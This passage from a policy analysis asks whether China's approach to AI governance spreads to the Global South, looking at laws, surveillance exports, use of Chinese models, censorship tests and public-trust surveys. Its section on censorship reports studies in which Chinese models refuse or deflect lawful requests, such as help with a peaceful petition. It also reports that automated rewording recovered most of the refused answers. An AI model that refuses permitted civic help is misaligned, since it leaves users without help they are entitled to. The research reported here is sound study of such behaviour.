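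Only 22% of the provisions in the paper's sample of twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. Eight of the jurisdictions belong to the Global South: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The only binding evaluation requirement among those eight was Brazil's for AI in the courts. The paper is inconsistent about whether South Korea, like the EU, legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but either way no Global South country in the sample does. If one of them had adopted a security assessment like China's, it should have shown up as this kind of requirement.

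The sample has large gaps, though. Only three of the eight, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, are on the July list of WAICO signatories. Vietnam and Kazakhstan are missing, as are Cambodia, Laos, Iran, Cuba and other states whose governments might favour China's approach. The researchers also excluded national security law, where a politically motivated assessment might well appear. They chose the sample for variety and warn against generalising from it, so the 22% covers only these twenty jurisdictions and this one kind of AI, not AI law worldwide.

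Their categories come partly from the EU Act, which makes European-style rules easier to find. Even so, outside South Korea, the governments in the sample that borrowed from the Act took its category of high-risk uses, and none adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Vietnam made the same choice, and its law mentions general-purpose models only as technology that the state wants to build and support.

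### The Brussels effect and its critics

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explains two routes by which EU rules spread. On the de jure route, legislatures use an EU law as a template, as Brazil did for its 2020 data protection law. On the de facto route, companies apply EU standards everywhere because a separate version for Europe would cost too much. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who developed the idea, also saw China's model gaining ground, especially in non-democratic countries. Vietnam does not fit this neatly, since its authoritarian government took a European template and added its own controls.

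Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the success of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. He expects governments to watch one another and copy selectively, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also found that few countries had copied the Act. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, while Canada and Brazil had only drafts. That count predates Vietnam's law, but the reasons for it still apply. The Act is hard to follow even for European lawyers, and it makes companies pay for audits and paperwork before they can sell anything.

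Bhatti, in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, argues that countries in the Global South are copying EU digital rules and that this harms them. She calls the spread of these rules "regulatory imperialism" and says that it raises costs for local firms and entrenches Western ones. She disagrees with CEPA less than it appears, because her main examples are the GDPR and the EU's laws on online platforms, while CEPA is discussing the AI Act. For AI, her argument works better as a warning of what could happen than as a description of what has happened. Vietnam's legislators also seem to have anticipated the problem, because they let companies classify their own systems and offered small firms vouchers for computing power.

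There is little evidence that the EU AI Act is spreading to the Global South through companies. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and just over half of those cited the Act in their disclosures. Of the companies that cited it, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, which comes to fewer than 100 companies. Nearly two-thirds of these are in North America or in European countries outside the EU, leaving about 35 in the rest of the world. Citing the Act in a disclosure is also much less than complying with it.

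A more basic objection is that companies can split AI compliance by market. Schwab and colleagues explain that the GDPR made firms rebuild the systems that store and process data, which left little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and write the full EU paperwork only for European customers. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code have good reason to use the safer version worldwide. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of the Act. The counterargument applies to a few large developers, almost none of them in the Global South, while the objection applies to most other AI products.

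EU rules can also reach companies through their customers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how this could affect firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. If a lender in the EU relies on a credit score produced in Lagos, the Act may apply directly to the Nigerian firm. Even if it doesn't, the lender's contract may require the firm to provide evidence of testing and human oversight. The paper uses legal analysis and invented business scenarios, so it shows how firms could be affected but doesn't measure how many have changed anything.

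They also date the EU's high-risk duties too early, to August 2026. The Commission's proposed delay became law in a regulation published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope notes that stand-alone systems now have 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. In Vietnam, high-risk systems already in use must comply by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Vietnamese companies are therefore due to face duties modelled on the EU's before European companies face the EU's own. A minister elsewhere could reasonably wait to see how both turn out.

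### Regional and UNESCO texts

Most governments in the Global South have no AI law, only strategies and shared principles, which are easier to adopt than laws and easier to ignore.

The African Union's strategy of July 2024 is the most independent of these. It is non-binding, and Okolo and Raji find that it shares some wording with the EU Act but classifies risk differently. It has four categories of risk, which are environmental risks, such as data centres straining water supplies; system-level risks, such as bias; structural risks, such as unemployment; and risks to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge and culture. China could readily endorse that last concern, but the same category includes threats to human rights and democracy.

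By July 2025, about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy. Six of them (Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Senegal and Zambia) were among the 13 African governments that signed the WAICO agreement a year later. Several of the other seven signatories may therefore be writing their first AI policies while their officials attend Chinese training. If China's approach spreads through capacity building, it is most likely to do so in these countries.

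In Southeast Asia, ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics is voluntary and addressed largely to companies, so Vietnam's binding law departs from regional practice as well as from China's. Latin American governments issued non-binding declarations in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024 that draw on UNESCO's work. Latin America also has closer ties to European rule-making. Five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty were Latin American, while none was African (Schwab et al.).

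UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has the widest formal support of any of these texts, because all 193 member states, including China, adopted it. It says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO also helps countries assess whether their laws, skills and institutions are ready for AI, which gives governments a source of policy advice other than the US, the EU and China. But the Recommendation isn't binding, and like the consensus votes in the General Assembly, near-universal support for it reveals little about what a government does in practice.

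In the Cambridge study of "pragmatic pluralism", Turobov and colleagues looked for patterns in 327 such documents from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. They used a language model for the first round of coding, checked quotations by hand and mapped the links between themes. All four forums prioritized the same ten themes, including education, gender equality and climate policy.

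This is good evidence that governments name similar problems, but much weaker evidence about whose rules they prefer, since the United States and China could both endorse themes as broad as "digital economy". The collection includes press releases and leaves out national laws. Both countries also belong to APEC and the G20, so the documents from half the forums do not reflect only what developing countries want.

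### Similar wording and actual enforcement

Vietnam requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio and video, and visible labels on deepfakes. China and the EU both have labelling rules, so the similar wording cannot show whose example Vietnam followed. Drafting history is much better evidence. In Chile, which is not on the WAICO list, an expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government had modelled its AI bill closely on the EU Act. The bill has stalled, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not backed it.

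A copied law may also have little effect. CEPA reports that Peru's two AI laws lack the oversight needed to make them work. Schwab and colleagues coded what the texts require and did not observe whether anyone complies. Vietnam's law will work much like the EU's if inspectors concentrate on risky software in banks and aircraft, but more like China's if they mainly use the ban on harmful falsified content against critics of the party. It is too early to tell, because most systems that were already running when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply.

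## What technology countries use and what their publics think

The thinking behind China's AI laws could spread through Chinese products even if no parliament copies the laws. Police who buy a Chinese camera network get tools that Chinese firms developed largely for Chinese police. Someone who asks the chatbot DeepSeek about a protest gets an answer from a model whose maker must satisfy Chinese regulators.

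### Surveillance exports

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 export deals for facial recognition and related systems between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of the deals and American firms 215. Some of the deals were for "safe city" or "smart city" systems, which connect cameras and software across a town, such as one that Huawei supplied to Laos. The data come from the references in a 2019 Carnegie report and from further searches of company websites and news coverage.

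That lead is small, and China exports a lot of most things, so the raw counts are weak evidence. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics equipment. Against that baseline, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was close to zero. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern. Mature democracies also bought from China, averaging 1.6 deals each, compared with 2.2 for autocracies and weak democracies.

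Beraja and colleagues measured unrest from news reports and found that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to sign a Chinese surveillance deal in a year when unrest was one standard deviation above normal. They found no such rise in the years before the unrest, in mature democracies, or in purchases from American firms. The estimate is shaky because the simplest version just misses the 5% threshold for statistical significance and the versions with more controls only roughly reach it.

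People who accuse China of exporting digital authoritarianism can point to the tools' origins. In earlier work, the same economists found that Chinese police forces bought facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and that firms with police contracts gained access to government data and became more likely to export. The usual reply, that the buyers' own politics drive demand, is supported by the timing, since governments bought when they faced trouble at home. Their imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not. The two views can both be right, because technology shaped by Chinese politics can still be bought in response to events in the buyer's country.

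Western firms also sell these systems. German companies made 124 smart-city deals, compared with 158 for Chinese companies. Among autocracies and weak democracies, the quality of elections declined in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Purchases from American firms were associated with a similar decline, though this finding is less certain. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to increase its control, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline.

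The correlation therefore shows that governments inclined to repression buy disproportionately from China. It can't show that buying from China made them more repressive, let alone that they adopted Chinese ideas about regulating AI. A government can buy cameras to identify protesters without sharing China's views on sovereignty. The data also end two years before China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, and they count deals that companies announced, so they may omit embarrassing ones.

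### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Their best-known models are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing such models, reported in March that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads in the past year. Fortune (2026) reported that by August Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google's models had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* attributes most of the Chinese lead to Qwen and some to DeepSeek, and found that few people had adopted Kimi by the start of 2026.

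Developers also pay to use Chinese models through other companies' servers. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, Chinese models processed about 5.16 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while American models processed 2.7 trillion. The figures are from February 2026. Developers who use OpenRouter are not typical users, and neither these totals nor the download counts show how much of the demand came from the Global South.

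American companies received about 93% of visits to chatbot websites in August 2025, even after visits to Chinese sites had jumped 460% in two months. These figures come from *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), which tracked visits from 135 countries for RAND, an American research organisation. The World Bank found that several Chinese tools got more than 90% of their use from inside China.

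DeepSeek does much better in some countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Republic World (2026), reporting on the same research, gave 25% for Iran, 23% for Syria and between 11% and 14% for Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has banned its own employees from using it, so it has some interest in how people see these numbers. It gives practical reasons for them: American services are restricted or hard to get in several of these countries, DeepSeek is free and needs no credit card, and Huawei has promoted it in Africa through phones and telecom services.

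Even DeepSeek's African share represents few people, because the market is small. Microsoft estimates that 14.1% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in late 2025. In a country with that rate of use where DeepSeek had 14% of users, about 2% of working-age people would be using it. Any effect on national attitudes to AI governance would have to start with that small group.

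American companies are a useful test of whether using a product brings political alignment. In August, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) described the growing appeal of Chinese models to American firms. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report says firms choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The political response in Washington was a proposal to bar them from federal contract work. But the United States can resist alignment more easily because it has strong AI companies of its own. A government with fewer alternatives might be more reluctant to offend its supplier.

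### Whether the censorship travels

Basu warns that a Chinese model might automatically censor content on liberal norms such as the right to protest, wherever people use it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked four Chinese models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in an American city and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place.

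So most of the censorship affects requests about China. In one case Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city, then refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. But 24% is still a lot. The American models refused none of the requests set in American cities, but 23% of those set in China. The experiment included no African or Latin American cities, so the result for fictional places is the best available guide to what an activist in Nairobi would find.

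The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to mobilise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They often refused to help people rally in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese internet censorship likewise found that censors cared more about collective action than about complaints. Liu and colleagues can't say whether regulation caused the pattern, because they observed how the models behaved but not how the companies trained them.

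A different problem is that Chinese models sometimes answer factual questions about other countries by discussing China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, including Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia before turning to the Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. Excluding Taiwan, about one in ten English answers neglected the country in favour of material about China. The figures below are for the ten most sensitive topics.

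| Model | Official Chinese content displaced the answer, English | Same questions, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic triggered these answers regardless of the country's relations with Beijing. Liu and colleagues found that the country mattered enormously, but the two findings may not conflict, because the tests measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted refusals to help, while CEIAS counted official Chinese phrasing in answers about a country's politics. The CEIAS test was also rougher, because the American model Claude scored the answers, CEIAS ran each question only once, and OpenRouter's suppliers may have added their own instructions.

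Few people in the Global South will use these models in Mandarin. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared answers about political figures in several languages and found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Some of those refusals may have occurred only because the model didn't recognise the person. Refusal counts can also understate how often models avoid political requests. Liu and colleagues found that the models dodged 23% of the political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

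A country that runs the model on its own servers avoids any censorship filter in the company's service, but not restrictions trained into the model. According to CEIAS, *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model still censored answers when researchers ran it locally. The same study gave QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, 10,030 sensitive prompts and recorded only 13 clear refusals, most of them about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Companies under the same Chinese rules have evidently built very different restrictions into their models.

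Retraining may not remove all of a model's refusals. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found refusals on Chinese politics and censorship in a version of R1, and apparently also in a version retrained by the American company Perplexity. The method searches for any topic a model will refuse, so it can show that some refusals survived but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. Persistent users can also get around refusals. On a separate set of requests, Liu and colleagues used automated rewording to recover 74.5% of the English answers that Chinese models had first refused.

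How much censorship an ordinary user of a Chinese model would notice depends on the questions. A Kenyan farmer asking about maize prices will probably never encounter any. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. On a broader range of social issues, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusals from DeepSeek in only 2.5% of English cases and 2.7% of Chinese ones, mostly on subjects sensitive in China.

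Avoiding Chinese models does not fully solve the problem either. Osmonbekov (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, 2026) reported that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. None of these tests measured whether the answers changed what users believe or what their governments do.

### Dependence on the supplier

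Who maintains the system around a model may matter more than the model's answers. Basu notes that companies such as Huawei hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which he thinks gives Beijing leverage over how these countries deploy the technology and which technical standards they follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found Chinese companies combining cloud services abroad with models in local languages, and expected China to export its own AI chips once it could make competitive ones at scale. A health ministry that rented its cloud services, models and chips from one supplier would find it hard to leave, even if its chatbot never discussed political topics such as Taiwan.

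The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that low prices and open models drive further adoption of Chinese AI. Daniels and Dohmen's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026) calls for the United States to respond with more open models of its own and looser licences. The House chairs' report warned that removing Chinese models from American companies later would take years. If that is true of a company like Airbnb, a small country's tax office would surely also need years to replace them.

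However, open weights create less dependence than the rest of the Chinese offer. Beijing cannot switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded, whereas Washington cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026. In the CEIAS comments on WAICO, Alicia García Herrero of the bank Natixis says that a company giving away its weights can't charge much for them, and she doubts that Chinese AI firms will earn enough to keep competing. If she is right, they may struggle to provide the updates that countries rely on.

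China therefore has more leverage over countries that rent Chinese cloud services or build on Chinese chips than over those that only download Qwen models. It can use that leverage to influence particular decisions, such as a vote on a technical standard or a contract renewal. A government could yield to China on several of these decisions without adopting any of China's AI rules.

### Whom the public trusts

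The most direct survey evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries. A median of 53% had "some" or "a lot" of trust in the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A median of 60% distrusted China to do so. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and polled Americans separately.

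China did much better in parts of the Global South than the medians suggest. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China to regulate AI than distrusted it. But at least half in all four countries also trusted the United States, including at least 60% in Kenya and Nigeria. Majorities in Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia trusted the EU too. These publics don't seem to be choosing China over the United States or the EU. In Brazil, Argentina and Mexico, about a third or fewer trusted the EU, but trust in China did not exceed distrust there.

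Pew also found that people generally trusted their own country more than the United States or China to regulate AI. That is as consistent with adopting a national law modeled on European law as it is with the Chinese principle that each state should decide for itself.

The survey covers only nine countries that most people would place in the Global South: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Four of them (Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa) have signed the WAICO agreement. Pew did not cover Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia or any of the poorest countries that have joined. It finished its interviews before China proposed WAICO and before the American restrictions on Anthropic's models, which may have changed some people's views.

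Even high trust in China on AI is weak evidence of support for its AI rules. In Turkey, 55% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it on AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable view, so many answers probably reflect feelings about China in general. Someone may like China because it built a railway nearby and know nothing about its algorithm filing rules. Trust may also reflect enthusiasm for AI. In Mexico, 56% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned, and excited people tended to trust the other regulators more too. Ipsos's 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America, so high trust in China in those two more excited regions could partly reflect optimism about the technology.

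Public opinion may have little influence on governments' choices. Several WAICO members, including Vietnam, Laos and Cuba, are one-party states where voters cannot remove the government. In democracies, ministers can sign an agreement about training and equipment without much public attention, and AI regulation decides few elections. Nigerians were among those most willing to trust China on AI, but their government was not on the July list of signatories, while Brazil's government signed even though its public was less trusting.
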